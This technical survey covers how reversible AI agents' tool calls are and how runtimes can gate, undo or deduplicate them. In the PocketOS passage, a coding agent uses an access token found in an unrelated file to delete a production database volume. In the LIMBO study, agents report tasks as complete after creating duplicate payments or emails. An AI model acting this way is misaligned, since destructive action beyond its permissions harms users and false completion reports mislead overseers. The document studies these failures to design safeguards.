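In a taxonomy from April 2026, Zhai and colleagues use reversibility to study what happens when a user changes their instructions while an agent is working. They sort actions into "idempotent", reversible, compensable and irreversible. The "idempotent" class covers actions that change nothing, but its formula would also include deleting data or overwriting a value, as in "set to 0".

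Their main proposition gives the cost of each past action that conflicts with the new instructions:

1. If the action changed nothing, there is nothing to undo and the cost is zero.
2. If it is reversible, the agent runs the inverse, usually at a small cost.
3. If it is compensable, the agent has to pay for the compensation, and no algorithm can avoid this.
4. If it is irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instructions.

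The proof of each case rests on the definition of the class, so the proposition is hard to dispute, but all the difficulty lies in assigning the classes correctly. The third case doesn't quite follow, because the proof relies on compensation having a cost "by definition", and the definition doesn't mention cost. Sending a short correction after an email may cost almost nothing.

A corollary is more doubtful. Zhai and colleagues define a task's reversibility ratio as the share of its available tools that belong to the first two classes, and state that a run of *n* steps should contain at least (1 − ratio) × *n* actions with unavoidable costs. If an agent has one tool that reads files and one that sends emails, the ratio is 0.5, so the corollary predicts at least five such actions in ten steps. But the agent might read nine files and send one email. The formula would need to use the share of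 calls rather than the share of tools.

They also propose a rule for rolling back. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, undoes what it can from there onwards, and continues. They prove that returning to this point minimizes cost, assuming that going back further costs more. The proof doesn't cover undoing one action and keeping the later ones. If an agent books a hotel and then orders a cake, and the user wants a different hotel, an agent following the rule cancels the cake as well. When two actions commute, undoing only the first may cost less.

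Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event. Just after the agent took its first compensable or irreversible action, the user announced a change that contradicted that action. The agent ran on the language model DeepSeek-V3, and another copy of the same model scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the change | Quality | Completed steps discarded |
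|---|---|---|
| Agent knew about the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| Roll back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Carry on under the new instructions without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 |

Rolling back to the conflict gave about the same quality as starting again and kept far more work. Part of this saving comes from the test's design, because the change always arrived right after the action it contradicted, when there was only one step to discard. For the same reason, the test couldn't show whether undoing later, unrelated steps is better than keeping them.

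The evidence that rolling back improves the final result is weaker. When Zhai and colleagues break the scores down by reversibility ratio, rolling back and carrying on tie at two of the four levels, and carrying on scores slightly higher at a third. The two sets of figures are also inconsistent, because the overall average of 2.78 for carrying on is no higher than its lowest score in that breakdown. With a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rolling back scored 2.07, ignoring the user scored 2.08, and starting again scored 2.48.

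The tools were simulated, so no compensation could fail because a real hotel refused to refund a deposit. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much work an agent can keep than of how many of its effects on the outside world it can undo.

### Five levels, from R0 to R4

Waghmare and Sufi published a more detailed classification in November 2026. They define each class for a call that succeeds as requested, and assess recovery from the point of view of the "principal", the person or agent whose existing authority is in question. The account-closing calls in the last column are illustrations.

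| Class | Condition | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes within the declared boundary | Act alone | `read_record`, if the access log lies outside the boundary |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the principal can write it back, and no outsider has observed the change | Act, then notify | `delete_record`, if the agent saved the record and may restore it |
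| R2, compensable | A known action reaches an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | `issue_refund`, if the payment service cancels refunds for a fixed fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort, or the call changes access, credentials, availability or something physical | Ask every time | `suspend_account` |
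| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act alone | `send_notice` |

The three conditions for R1 are a useful checklist. For example, an audit log may record every old value, but an agent can't restore those values without permission to write them back. If a call's R1 class depends on prior-state capture, the client must confirm that the copy exists before the call runs. Otherwise, the call gets the class it would have without a copy. A call that the classifier doesn't recognise counts as R4.

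R3 works less well as a step on a scale, because a higher class doesn't always mean a less complete recovery. Deleting a record that an administrator can restore perfectly is still R3 if the agent can't restore it alone, while a refund that leaves the company with a small loss would be R2. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that R3 combines recovery that needs a person with whole categories of action, such as changes to access, which is why `suspend_account` is R3 even if reactivation takes one click. The mixture may be acceptable for a gate, which mainly determines whether to ask somebody.

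### Testing whether an undo works

Waghmare and Sufi also checked several undo procedures by running them. In the file tests, the test software saved a copy of a file before an agent edited it. Sometimes another person edited the file after the agent did. They then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit, including a three-way merge, which compares the saved version, the agent's version and the current one. Each result below was the same for all four versions of the test file.

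| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the saved file | Restore it only if nobody has changed the file since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Later work lost | Stopped, later work kept | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| Someone edited the same line | Later work lost | Stopped, later work kept | Stopped, later work kept |

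The software withheld the edit when it couldn't save a copy first. Restoring the whole file caused the same problem as the erased deposit in the previous section. Merging avoids this problem if the two edits don't overlap; otherwise, a person has to decide.

In a second set of tests, Waghmare and Sufi ran tools for Git and for SQLite, a small database, and then tried to undo what the tools had done.

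| Action | Attempted undo | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Save changes to Git as a commit | Soft reset, which removes the commit but keeps the files | Earlier state restored |
| Make a commit that completes a pending merge | The same reset | Files restored, but Git no longer records that a merge was pending |
| Make a commit, after which a colleague makes another | Step the branch back by one commit | The colleague's commit leaves the branch and the agent's stays |
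| Create a database table | Delete the table | Earlier state restored |
| Create a table that numbers its rows automatically | Delete the table | An empty internal table remains |
| Create a table, to which someone adds a row | Delete the table | Earlier state restored, but the new row is lost |
| Change a row | Issue the database's rollback command | No effect, because the change has already committed |
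| Change a row, after which someone changes another row | Write the saved value back | Agent's change removed, later change kept |

Several of the procedures work only under conditions that aren't clear from their names, although all of them sound like an undo. Waghmare and Sufi had provisionally rated the Git commit tool R1 before the tests, but the test with a pending merge shows that this rating needs a condition, at least for the undo they had documented.

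Whether a state counts as "restored" depends on which parts of it were chosen for comparison. The Git comparison covered the latest commit, the files, the changes waiting for the next commit and the markers of a pending merge. It left out timestamps and Git's private log of earlier positions.

The table with the added row is a difficult case even in theory. Korth and colleagues would ask what state the database would be in if the agent's call had never happened. There would have been no table and so no added row, which makes deleting the table correct by that standard. The person who added the row would probably object to losing it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore check separately whether the mistaken effect is gone and whether later legitimate work has survived.

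A tool called "close tab" has no fixed reversibility class, because its effects can depend on software outside the agent's control. In a third set of tests, the researchers closed browser tabs containing unsaved text. When the text was in a simple text box, they could recover it by reopening the tab in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three browsers.

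Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims, so the results don't measure how often an undo fails in practice. But one failure is enough to refute a claim that an undo always works.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental companies to manage their bookings. The startup's founder, Jer Crane, gave the most detailed account of the damage the next day in a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

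The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing, it ran into a problem with a login credential. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing domain names and hadn't known that it also allowed deletion. The agent made one request, `volumeDelete`, and Railway's programming interface (API) carried it out without requiring confirmation.

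The volume held the production data, and its backups disappeared with it. PocketOS restored the newest backup Crane could find, but it was three months old, so all bookings and customer sign-ups since then were missing. On Saturday, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the missing data.

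The deleted data could be restored. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026, ABC News), Crane says that Railway's chief executive "got our data restored within 30 minutes" of finding out. The chief executive, Jake Cooper, gave ABC the same figure, counted from when he and Crane made contact. Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), also reports that the customer has all its data back.

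PocketOS recovered its database, so the widely repeated story that it lost the database and backups for good is wrong. It did permanently lose about two days of normal business and a great deal of labour. It presumably also had to reconcile the recovered database with the bookings its customers had made or rebuilt in the meantime, which is the usual problem when others write data before an action is undone.

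Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not the customer has set up backups. Crane could not restore these copies and had no way to know they existed. The deletion had also made the customer's own backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. The deletion was therefore irreversible for the agent and Crane, but not for Railway's staff.

Whether a customer could cancel a deletion also depended on how they made it. Railway allowed 48 hours to cancel a volume deletion made through its website, but the same deletion through the API took effect immediately. Another customer had run into this eleven days earlier. In antjanlaban (2026), *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, the customer reports using `volumeDelete` on the wrong volume and asks for any available copy. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate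 and permanent, and the thread records no recovery. PocketOS got its data back after the same kind of request, but it's unclear from the thread whether a disaster backup could have saved the other customer's data too.

The backups also do not cover every deletion. In docrocket-mad (2026), *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had lost production data through a command inside the database asked Railway for the kind of recovery that PocketOS had received. According to the answer marked as the solution, Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a volume, but not a valid command run by a user in a working database. The customer then began reconstructing the data from the database's own log.

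A gate should have treated `volumeDelete` as irreversible in April, even though the data was eventually recovered. Railway's documentation described the deletion as permanent, and a copy that the customer doesn't know about and can't demand is a poor reason to let a call run unattended.

Railway has since given deletions through the API the same 48-hour delay and has also delayed the deletion of backups. The request's name and arguments are unchanged, but a customer now has two days to cancel the deletion. A label from March would now be out of date, though in this case the error would be on the cautious side.

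### Learning reversibility from behaviour

All the classifications so far depend on somebody describing what a tool does. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, have tried to measure reversibility from behaviour instead. In an early example from 2017, which Waghmare and Sufi cite as a precedent, Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues had an agent learn to return to its starting state as well as do its task. The agent abandons its attempt at the task when it estimates that it will soon be unable to return.

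In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a measure called relative reachability. It compares the states that the agent can still reach with those that it could have reached from a baseline state, and penalises the agent for the difference. Let *R*(*x*, *y*) be a number between 0 and 1 that shows how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*. If the agent is in state *s*, the baseline is *s*₀ and there are *N* possible states, the penalty is

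(1/*N*) × the sum over all states *y* of max(*R*(*s*₀, *y*) − *R*(*s*, *y*), 0).

Suppose a room contains two vases that the agent can break but not repair, and count each state as either reachable (1) or not (0). Each vase may be whole or broken, so there are four states, and the agent can reach all of them while both vases are whole. The penalty is the fraction of these states that the agent can no longer reach. After breaking one vase, it can reach two states, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. After breaking both, it can reach only one, and the penalty rises to 0.75. A test of whether the agent can return to the start would give the same result after one broken vase as after two, so an agent that had broken the first would have no reason to spare the second. Unlike the classes above, relative reachability measures how much an irreversible action reduces what the agent can reach.

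Choosing a baseline turned out to be difficult. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that have nothing to do with it, such as a person eating their lunch. If it is the state that would have resulted from the agent never acting, the agent may undo the useful result of its own work to make the world match that baseline. Krakovna and colleagues chose to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. An overseer who restores an old backup must similarly choose between returning to the earlier state and recreating the state that would have existed without the mistake.

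Measuring reachability requires a good model of the environment, which is feasible for a small simulated room but not for a payment network. In 2021, Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues took a simpler approach, training a neural network to predict which of two moments in an agent's recorded experience came first. If whole vases always come before broken ones, breaking a vase is probably irreversible. Closing a door is probably reversible if the recordings show open doors before closed ones about as often as the reverse. The method needs no labels because the recordings already contain the order. In simple simulated tasks, agents that used these estimates to reject risky actions learned to avoid side effects entirely.

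The same idea could in principle work on a company's logs. If accounts often go from active to suspended and back, `suspend_account` is probably reversible, whatever its author declared. This would check labels without relying on anyone's word, a considerable advantage when tools come from strangers.

But the estimate reflects what people have done, not what they could do. If nobody has ever needed to restore a deleted record, deletion will look irreversible even when good backups exist. That error is only inconvenient, but the opposite error is more serious. For example, bookings may seem reversible because customers often cancel and rebook the same flight, even though each cancellation incurs a fee that the booking log doesn't show. And if the training data contains no cases of an agent deleting a production database, the learner has little basis for classifying the first attempt.

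Later work mostly moved away from counting states. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed measuring how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals, and Krakovna's group later rewarded agents for keeping possible future tasks achievable. The closest successor for tool calls is probably POLAR, a 2026 system. Waghmare and Sufi write that it searches for sequences of calls that could reverse a proposed call, and rejects the call if its reversibility is too low. Its search uses an ontology, a structured description of the relevant concepts and how they relate, so it again relies on someone having described the tools' domain correctly.

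## Unknown outcomes and effects on the outside world

The reversibility classes described so far assume that the caller knows whether a call took effect, but after a timeout it often doesn't know. Even when it does, other people may act on the effect before anyone tries to undo it.

### A payment that times out

Suppose an agent charges a customer's card 100 dollars for an order and gets no reply. The request may never have reached the payment service. The service may have charged the card and then failed to deliver its reply. Or the request may still be waiting in a queue, in which case the service will charge the card later. The client sees the same timeout in all three cases, but it still has to do something about the order:

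| What the client does | If the charge went through | If it never does |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the charge again | The customer pays 200 dollars | The customer pays 100 dollars, as intended |
| Assumes success and ships the order | The order is complete | The company ships goods that nobody paid for |
| Cancels the order and refunds 100 dollars | The customer gets their money back | The company gives away 100 dollars |
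| Cancels the order without a refund | The customer has paid for nothing | Nobody owes anything |

Each response is right in only one of the two columns. The client can wait instead of choosing, but then the order stays unfinished.

In a database, this doubt is temporary because the computers involved run a recovery protocol after a failure that settles what happened. Trofimov and Novikov point out that a tool run by another company doesn't take part in such a protocol, so the outcome stays unknown until the tool offers a way to resolve it. For example, a refund tool could look up the charge and refund it only if it exists. The client could then call the tool without knowing whether the charge went through, as long as the original charge isn't still in the queue.

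### Idempotency keys and status queries

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, which the client invents for the intended charge and sends with every attempt:

1. The client sends the charge with the key `order-512`.
2. The service charges the card and stores the key with the result.
3. The reply gets lost, so the client sends the same request with the same key.
4. The service recognises the key and returns the stored result without charging the card again.

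A request to charge 100 dollars becomes idempotent when it includes a key such as `order-512`. According to *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), the payment company Stripe rejects a repeated key if the other details of the request have changed.

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that a service may store an idempotency key only for a certain period, after which a retry may repeat the action. The stored result can also be out of date. If somebody has refunded a charge since the first call, the service will still report that the charge succeeded.

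A client can instead send a status query to check whether the charge exists. If it does, the client can avoid repeating it. If no charge appears, repeating it could still create a duplicate, because the service may be slow to show new charges or the original request may still be on its way.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem. Li compares a situation in which the original request has vanished with one in which the service will carry it out after a delay δ. Li assumes that the client acts only on what it observes, and that in the first situation it always completes the task within time *T*, which it can do only by sending the request again. If δ is long enough, every check before *T* gives the same answer in both situations, so the client also sends the request again in the second, and the customer pays twice.

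The proof allows two solutions. If the client knows the longest possible delay, it can wait that long, plus the time the service takes to show new charges, and then check for the charge. Or it can send both requests with the same key, so that the service carries out only the one that arrives first.

### How leading models handle unknown outcomes

In September 2026, Li tested how often AI agents duplicate an action after a fault. The agents worked in LIMBO, which simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. A typical task was to bill several customers and then notify the finance team. The test software injected faults into particular requests and recorded every effect that actually occurred. The agents had instructions to do everything exactly once, and they could check records, wait, or ask a simulated operator who knew what had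 happened.

The study comprised 25,930 runs with nine models. The main results below cover six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and two weaker ones. (Li collected incomplete data for the ninth, GPT-4.1.)

| What happened | What the agent saw | Duplicates, leading models | Duplicates, weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service acted, but its reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
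| The service acted, but reported an error | Server error | 8% | 47% |
| The service acted 90 seconds after the request | Timeout | 56% | About 70% |
| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

The leading models handled lost replies almost perfectly because they checked whether the action had taken effect before repeating it. Checking failed when the original request was still pending, because the agent found no effect, sent the request again and created a duplicate. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating the request also created duplicates. Nearly all of them had waited for the service's documented display lag, but they counted it from the timeout instead of from when the original request would take effect, which was unknown.

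For in-flight requests, the duplicate rate ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. The models barely differed when the network delivered a request twice. In that case the agent receives only a success response and has no reason to check, so the 74% duplicate rate probably reflects how many of LIMBO's services lack idempotency keys more than anything about the models.

Leading models duplicated 28% of the writes they could check immediately, but only 13% of those they had no means of checking. When they couldn't check, they usually asked the operator. LIMBO also tested a safety layer that announced it would verify before any repeat, although its check, like the models' own, couldn't detect in-flight requests. With this layer, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator less often, and its duplication rate on those requests rose from 50% to 71%.

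The agents repeated irreversible actions, such as emails, in 9.6% of cases without checking first, and reversible ones in 6.3%. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that models take more care with irreversible actions. In the main experiment, 1,279 runs contained a duplicate, and in 90% of them the agent reported the task as completed. A reviewer who relies on the agent's report would therefore miss most duplicates, including those that somebody could still refund.

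Li also compared several remedies:

- **Automatic retries.** When client software silently retried failed requests, the share of runs that finished without a duplicate fell from 72% to 50%.
- **Waiting.** With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking worked in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour worked in only 84%, and the average run took 50 minutes.
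- **Keys.** When every service accepted keys, agents used them in 98% of runs without further prompting, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry. In the tests with in-flight requests, agents repeated a request under its original key 432 times and never caused a duplicate. Client software could therefore prevent more duplicates by assigning one key to each intended action and not letting the model change it.

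Li injected the faults, so these rates don't measure how often duplicates occur in practice. Ordinary users might also see more duplicates after a given fault, because few people tell an agent to do everything exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on the faults that an immediate check could resolve.

If a service offers no keys, the client has to check, wait, retry or ask someone. Zhu and colleagues built a planner that tracks every situation still consistent with the evidence. Two locally run models reached a verifiably safe completion on 30 of 58 tasks with the planner's advice, and on 9 with the evidence alone. In both conditions, a separate check blocked any action that could cause a violation in any remaining situation. In another test, simple fixed rules did as well as the planner, at 28 of 37 each. The planner also needs a list of possible outcomes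 and delays for each tool, which few services are likely to publish.

### When MCP tells a client to try again

In the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, clients resend a request if the connection breaks during the response. According to the protocol's list of changes, they "MUST" do so with a new request ID, so the ID can't serve as an idempotency key.

The rule for servers doesn't determine the outcome either. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the part of the specification that covers these connections, requires a server to treat a closed response stream as a cancellation. The server should then stop work "as soon as practical" and must send nothing more about the request. But stopping doesn't reverse completed actions, such as a refund the server has already paid.

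Read literally, the rule requires the client to take the first gamble in the payment table with every tool, idempotent or not. A milder and safer reading is that a client that still needs an answer has to start a new request because it can't resume the old one. A client could repeat a call automatically if a trusted server labels the tool read-only or idempotent, or if the tool accepts an idempotency key. For any other call, it should look for evidence of the first attempt and ask a person if it still can't tell what happened.

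The revision also introduced a deliberate repeat. When a server asks for more information partway through a call, the client sends the original call again with the answers. If the tool had already paid a refund before asking, it might pay a second one. A server can prevent this by putting its own identifier in the data the client sends back, but the protocol leaves that to the server's developer. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP".

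An optional extension for long-running tasks comes closer to a solution. The server returns a handle that the client can use to check the task's status. But the reply containing the handle can also get lost, so, as Trofimov and Novikov observe, the extension moves the unknown outcome one request earlier without removing it.

### The output commit problem

A call may be impossible to undo once somebody has reacted to it, even if its outcome is certain. In the 1980s, researchers in fault-tolerant computing studied a version of this problem in systems where programs exchange messages and regularly save their state. After a crash, a program restarts from its last saved state. If it had sent a message after saving that state, the receiving program also has to return to a state before the message arrived. Otherwise, the receiver would hold a message that the restarted program has no record of sending.

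*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, uses "the outside world" for everything that cannot roll back, such as a printer or a customer who has taken cash from a machine. Before a system sends output there, it must ensure that it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later. Researchers call this the output commit problem.

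Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini of IBM published a method for such systems in 1984. Their patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, includes an example with a printer:

1. Program A receives a message and, because of it, sends a message to program B.
2. B processes A's message and produces a line of text for the printer.
3. B has saved the message it received, but A hasn't yet saved the one that started the chain.
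4. If A crashed now, that first message could disappear, and B would have printed a line with no cause. B therefore holds the line back until A has saved its message.

In the meantime, both programs keep running and exchanging messages with other programs in the system, because those can roll back if necessary. Only output to the outside world has to wait. Elnozahy and colleagues list this delay as one of the two main drawbacks of dealing with the outside world.

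The patent also describes an exception in which the system may send uncommitted output to an outside database, if that database can wait for a final signal to commit or abort. The boundary of the outside world therefore depends on which systems can cooperate in undoing an action, and it may not match the edge of the company's network.

Output commit protects against crashes, but it doesn't stop an agent from sending an email it shouldn't have sent. An agent's runtime therefore has to hold output until the decision is settled, not just until the data is safely stored. The runtimes that follow Gray in deferring real actions do this, typically by waiting until the whole task has passed its checks.

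### Disclosure

Sometimes the only effect of a tool call is that somebody learns something. Suppose an agent emails a customer's card details to the wrong person. Restoring the company's databases from backup won't undo this, because the details are now in the recipient's inbox or memory, which the backup doesn't cover.

A company can sometimes make disclosed information useless. It can change a leaked password, and a bank can replace a card whose number has leaked. These disclosures are compensable, at some cost, if nobody has used the information first. A medical diagnosis can't be replaced, so disclosing it is irreversible.

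A call can disclose information without changing anything in the systems of the company running the agent. To fetch a web page, an agent sends the page's address to a server, and the address can include any text the agent chooses, such as a customer's card number. The company's data stays the same, so *a*(*s*) = *s* holds if *s* covers only the company's systems. But the owner of the web server now has the number, probably in a log file.

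Searches and lookups send their arguments out in the same way. Since July 2026, an MCP server can also have clients copy certain arguments into a request's headers, where systems along the route can read them without opening the message. Model Context Protocol gives a harmless example, the region in which to run a database query. If a tool's author chose the customer's name instead, more systems would see it.

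An honest author could therefore label a web-fetching tool read-only, and a client that skips the prompt for read-only tools would send the card number without asking the user. Setting `openWorldHint` to true may not help, because its suggested use is to check the tool's output for untrusted content. To prevent disclosure, a gate has to examine the outgoing arguments, especially if an earlier call has given the agent private data.

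### Three tests of "open world"

Trofimov and Novikov hold that compensation stops working once an outside party has observed an effect and acted on it. A supplier who receives an order may start production, and withdrawing the order doesn't reverse that. This suggests that a gate could check whether anyone whose actions the runtime can't roll back could observe the effect before the caller can withdraw it.

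Suppose an agent mistakenly announces on a company intranet that the office will be closed on Friday, and corrects the post an hour later. Some employees may already have cancelled meetings, and the runtime can't reinstate them. The post therefore counts as open-world for the purpose of undoing it, even though it would be closed-world if "open world" meant anything outside the corporate network. It is also more or less closed-world for the purpose of keeping trade secrets from competitors.

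An agent publishes a file containing a password in a public code repository and removes it a minute later. Version control restores the earlier files exactly, but the password remains in the repository's history unless somebody rewrites that history. Anyone could also have copied the password during that minute. The company probably can't find out who, if anyone, did, so it should assume that someone did and change the password.

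Deleting a message before any person or program has seen it restores everything that matters, because nobody can have reacted to it. But it is hard to confirm that nobody saw it. A company's own chat server may record who has opened a message, but another company's mail server probably won't share that information, and a notification on the recipient's phone may already have displayed the first line. The gate also has to classify the call before it runs, when nobody knows how soon the recipient will look. It should treat sending the message as irreversible unless the service guarantees a delay, even though a reviewer may later find that no harm was done.

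A single true-or-false label can't express these differences. A declaration would be more useful if it specified who can observe the effect and when they can first observe it.

### Eight ways for a workflow to go wrong

Unknown outcomes and outside reactions belong to a broader class of failures in which the result is wrong even though every call may have worked correctly. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent with a 1,500-euro trip budget. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they cost 1,600 euros. The agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the user has paid 900 euros for a trip that won't happen.

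They catalogue eight such anomalies:

| Anomaly | Example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | An agent repeats a payment after a timeout, and both go through | A way for the service to recognise repeats |
| Missing effect | An agent completes an order on the assumption that an unconfirmed payment worked | A reliable answer about the outcome |
| Orphaned compensation | An agent refunds a payment without knowing whether it took place | The same answer, before any refund |
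| Uncompensated residue | A non-refundable flight outlives the cancelled trip | A working cancellation, or holding back the purchase |
| Premature effect | A job offer goes out before the manager has approved it, and the manager then refuses | A preview, or a hold that expires |
| Contaminated dependency | One branch of a task sends invitations naming a room that another branch reserved and then released | Tracking which actions depend on which |
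| Conflicting effects | Two coding agents publish incompatible changes to the same file | Something that puts the changes in order |
| Phantom compensation | A company withdraws an offer after a supplier has already acted on it | Control over who sees the offer and when |

The first three anomalies correspond to the three risky ways a client can respond to an unknown outcome: repeating the call, assuming success or compensating. The next three arise within one workflow, when an effect outlasts the workflow, happens too early or depends on something that later disappears. The last two involve another party, either a second workflow or an outsider.

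An orphaned compensation counts as an anomaly even if the payment turns out to have gone through, because the client issued the refund without evidence of the payment. Premature and conflicting effects count as anomalies only if the overseer wants a stricter guarantee. For example, a company that is content to send offers early and withdraw some later hasn't made an error by its own standards.

The catalogue covers only consistency problems. It leaves out an agent that books the wrong city, a security breach, and a tool whose author mislabelled it. Trofimov and Novikov compared the catalogue with the stated features of six systems for running agents, including RAC, Atomix and Cordon. None of the six systems covers all eight anomalies, and none can control how outsiders react.

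### Four limits

From the catalogue, Trofimov and Novikov derive four limits on what a runtime can guarantee when it can only call tools and read their replies:

1. **Unknown outcomes.** Suppose a tool offers no safe way to repeat a call, no status query and no lasting receipt. After an ambiguous reply, no runtime can both finish the workflow and guarantee that it avoids the first four anomalies.
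2. **Conflicts.** If two irreversible effects conflict and nothing has put them in order, there is no general way to repair the result.
3. **Outside reactions.** Withdrawing an effect doesn't withdraw what an outsider has already done in response.
4. **Several irreversible effects.** A runtime can't make irreversible calls to different tools succeed or fail together, because a crash can always come between them.

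They present these limits as consequences of their definitions and leave formal proofs to later work. The first limit has the strongest independent support. It is the dilemma in the payment table, and Li's proof covers the case where a client can check but has neither a key nor a maximum delay. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge the fourth limit for Atomix.

All four limits apply to guarantees that must hold for every tool. A company can often do better with particular tools by choosing a payment service that accepts keys, or by asking a supplier to wait a day before acting on an order. Three of the limits would disappear if the tool or a shared resource offered more features, such as a status query, an ordering service or a shared commit. The limit on outside reactions would remain because no feature of a tool can undo what a person has already done, so the only protection is to keep people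 from seeing the effect too early.

### Quotes, drafts, holds and delayed sending

Several familiar features of online services provide that protection by letting a client learn or prepare something before the final effect occurs.

A quote shows what an action would cost or do without carrying it out. Two quotes would have shown the travel agent a total of 1,600 euros before it bought anything. The price may still change before the purchase unless the seller guarantees it for a time. The software equivalent is a dry run, which lists the changes a command would make.

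Saving a message as a draft separates writing it from sending it. Zhu and colleagues note that removing a draft can restore a local object to its earlier state, but deleting a record can't retract a delivered message. If the company replaced `send_notice` with one tool that writes a draft and another that sends it, the gate could let the drafting tool run unattended and stop only the sending tool. A reviewer would also see the exact text the customer will receive. The draft has to stay private, since a colleague who reads it in a shared folder may act on it.

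A hold reserves something for a limited time and lapses unless the client confirms it. The travel agent could have placed holds on the flight and the hotel, seen the total and let both lapse. Holds also reduce the damage from unknown outcomes. If a request for a hold times out, the client can place another, and the first hold, if it was created, will expire. The client can also safely repeat a confirmation that times out, if the service accepts only one confirmation per hold.

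A hold still affects other people while it lasts. Another traveller may see that the hotel is full and book elsewhere, and a hold on a customer's card reduces what they can spend. Trofimov and Novikov therefore include visibility, expiry and release among the things a tool should declare about its holds.

Delayed sending gives the client time to cancel an email. The runtime can impose the delay by keeping the request in its own queue, which works with any tool but leaves the agent without a result in the meantime. Alternatively, the service can accept the email and send it later. The agent then gets an immediate reply, but depends on the service to honour a cancellation. If the cancellation request times out shortly before the email is due, the outcome is again unknown to the client.

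An overseer should class a delayed call as reversible only after checking that somebody will look at it before the delay ends. Ten minutes is long enough for a user who notices a wrong address straight away, but too short for an auditor who samples the agent's work every two weeks. Once the runtime releases an effect, the extra options that the delay provided are gone. In Cordon, Chen and colleagues treat released effects as matters for audit or compensation and promise rollback only for local state.

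These features don't suit every task. An agent negotiating with a supplier has to send an offer, not just draft one, to find out what the supplier will accept. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that compensation is sometimes the best achievable guarantee here. The company can withdraw a bad offer or pay to settle the matter, so the gate has to assess whether that would be acceptable before the offer goes out.

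## How effects combine in a chain of calls

A gate usually checks one call at a time, but agents make calls in chains, so an overseer also needs to know what somebody could undo if the whole chain turned out to be a mistake. The obvious rule is to put a chain in the same class as its least reversible call, with classes ranked from exactly reversible through compensable to irreversible. In the account closure, nobody can recall the notice, so the whole closure is irreversible.

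Waghmare and Sufi use the same rule within a single call, where the highest-ranked effect determines the class. The rule is easy to compute and is provably correct in one important case.

### Undoing a chain in reverse

Suppose call *a*₁ has an undo *b*₁ and call *a*₂ has an undo *b*₂, so that *b*₁(*a*₁(*s*)) = *s* and *b*₂(*a*₂(*s*)) = *s* for every state *s*. After both calls, the state is *a*₂(*a*₁(*s*)). Now run the undos, starting with the most recent call:

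1. *b*₂(*a*₂(*a*₁(*s*))) = *a*₁(*s*), because *b*₂ reverses *a*₂ from any state, including *a*₁(*s*).
2. *b*₁(*a*₁(*s*)) = *s*.

The same argument covers a chain of any length, because undoing the last call leaves a chain that is one call shorter. A chain of exactly reversible calls is therefore exactly reversible if the agent undoes the calls in reverse order. For example, if an agent adds 10 to a balance of 100 and then doubles it, the balance is 220. Halving it and then subtracting 10 restores the original 100, but subtracting 10 first and then halving gives 105.

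The proof assumes that nobody else changes the same data in the meantime, and that every undo is still available when it is needed. Software can often check the first assumption. In Waghmare and Sufi's Git tests, stepping a branch back removed the wrong commit when a colleague had committed in the meantime. A guard that first checked which commit was the latest stopped the undo, keeping the colleague's work. The second assumption is harder to check because it depends on the rest of the chain.

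### Chains that are worse than their worst step

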